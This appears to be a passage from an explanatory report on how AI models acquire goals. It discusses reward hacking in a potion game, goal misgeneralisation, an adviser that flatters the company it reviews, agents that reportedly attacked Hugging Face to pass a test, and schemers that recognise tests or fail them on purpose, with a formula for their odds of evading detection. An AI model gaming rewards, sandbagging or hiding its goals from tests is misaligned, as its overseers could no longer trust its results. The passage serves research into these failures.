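The models' preferences were strongly patterned, but not all of the patterns were useful. Three models chose easy potions more often than people did, which makes sense if the aim is to succeed. Most also preferred the first potion listed, which gave no advantage. Separate runs of the same model varied little, and no model matched any individual person as closely as people matched one another. Asking the models to reason step by step or to act like the student participants made little difference overall.

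Molinaro and colleagues describe the repeated use of a solved recipe as reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring instead of doing what the scoring was meant to encourage. The label is debatable, since neither the models nor the people were told to learn every potion, though the people may have expected more strongly that a game is for exploring. The experiment is good evidence that models and people set different goals in the same situation. It's weaker evidence about lasting goals, because the game required a choice every round and the model didn't need to keep any goal after it ended.

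### Departures close to the training signal

Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training, then competently pursues it in new situations. The network that went to the corner where the cheese had always been is a simple case. It had learned a wrong goal, but one closely tied to what its training rewarded.

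More varied training can separate such goals. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 of every 100 training mazes. A network that always goes to the corner succeeds 99% of the time, so training can correct it only in the remaining 1% of mazes. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of 100 squares, the same network succeeds 1% of the time, and training corrects it quickly. This works only for variations that developers think to include.

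Much of the odd behaviour in these experiments has a plausible source in training. Raters tend to like answers they want to hear, players collect keys in games, and a solved recipe reliably earns a success message. Together with the agreement between models, this counts against the idea that each system gets an arbitrary goal. But these explanations came after the behaviour was observed, and models learn from so much text that you could find a source for almost anything they do. A better test would be to predict a model's odd preferences from its training before measuring them.

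None of this makes the resulting goals safe. Suppose a company asks an AI adviser to review its accounts, and the adviser prefers questions whose answers the company will like. It may spend its time on the healthy parts of the business and never examine the debts. This preference departs from helpfulness only in a small and understandable way, but the company could still go bankrupt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to pass their test, a goal about as close to the training signal as possible.

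When departures are predictable, developers at least know where to look for them. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, based on profiles from American census data. The model's political bias fell, including in situations outside the retraining. This suggests that developers can deliberately change a model's stated preferences. Given Zhou and Ackerman's result, they would also have to check whether its behaviour changed.

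### Tests that a system can recognise

In all these experiments, a model that understood its situation could probably tell that someone was testing it, because people rarely ask an assistant to choose between a parrot and property rights for AIs, or to brew the same six potions 144 times. A schemer that recognized the test would behave well, but Arghal and colleagues note that a system might also fail a safety test on purpose if that served its goal.

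How much this matters depends on how reliably the system recognises tests. Suppose a schemer misbehaves whenever it fails to notice that it is being tested, and recognises each test with probability r. Its chance of getting through n tests undetected is

$$r^n$$

if its chances of recognising them are independent. With 50 tests, a schemer that recognises 90% of them gets through about 0.5% of the time, while one that recognises 99.9% gets through about 95% of the time. If all the tests have the same telltale feature, its chances aren't independent, and adding more tests of the same kind may not help.

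There is little sign that the models in these studies were hiding long-term goals, but the experiments weren't designed to test for that. They are better evidence about ordinary habits, such as avoiding bad news, than about how a system would behave if it had a reason to conceal its goals. Results from a model that can't conceal its goals also can't show what a more capable model would do.

Looking inside a system might avoid the problem, since a schemer would need some internal record of its real goal. But Arghal and colleagues could train their probes to find the goal square because they already knew where it was in every grid. To train a probe for hidden goals in the same way, researchers would need systems whose hidden goals they already knew.
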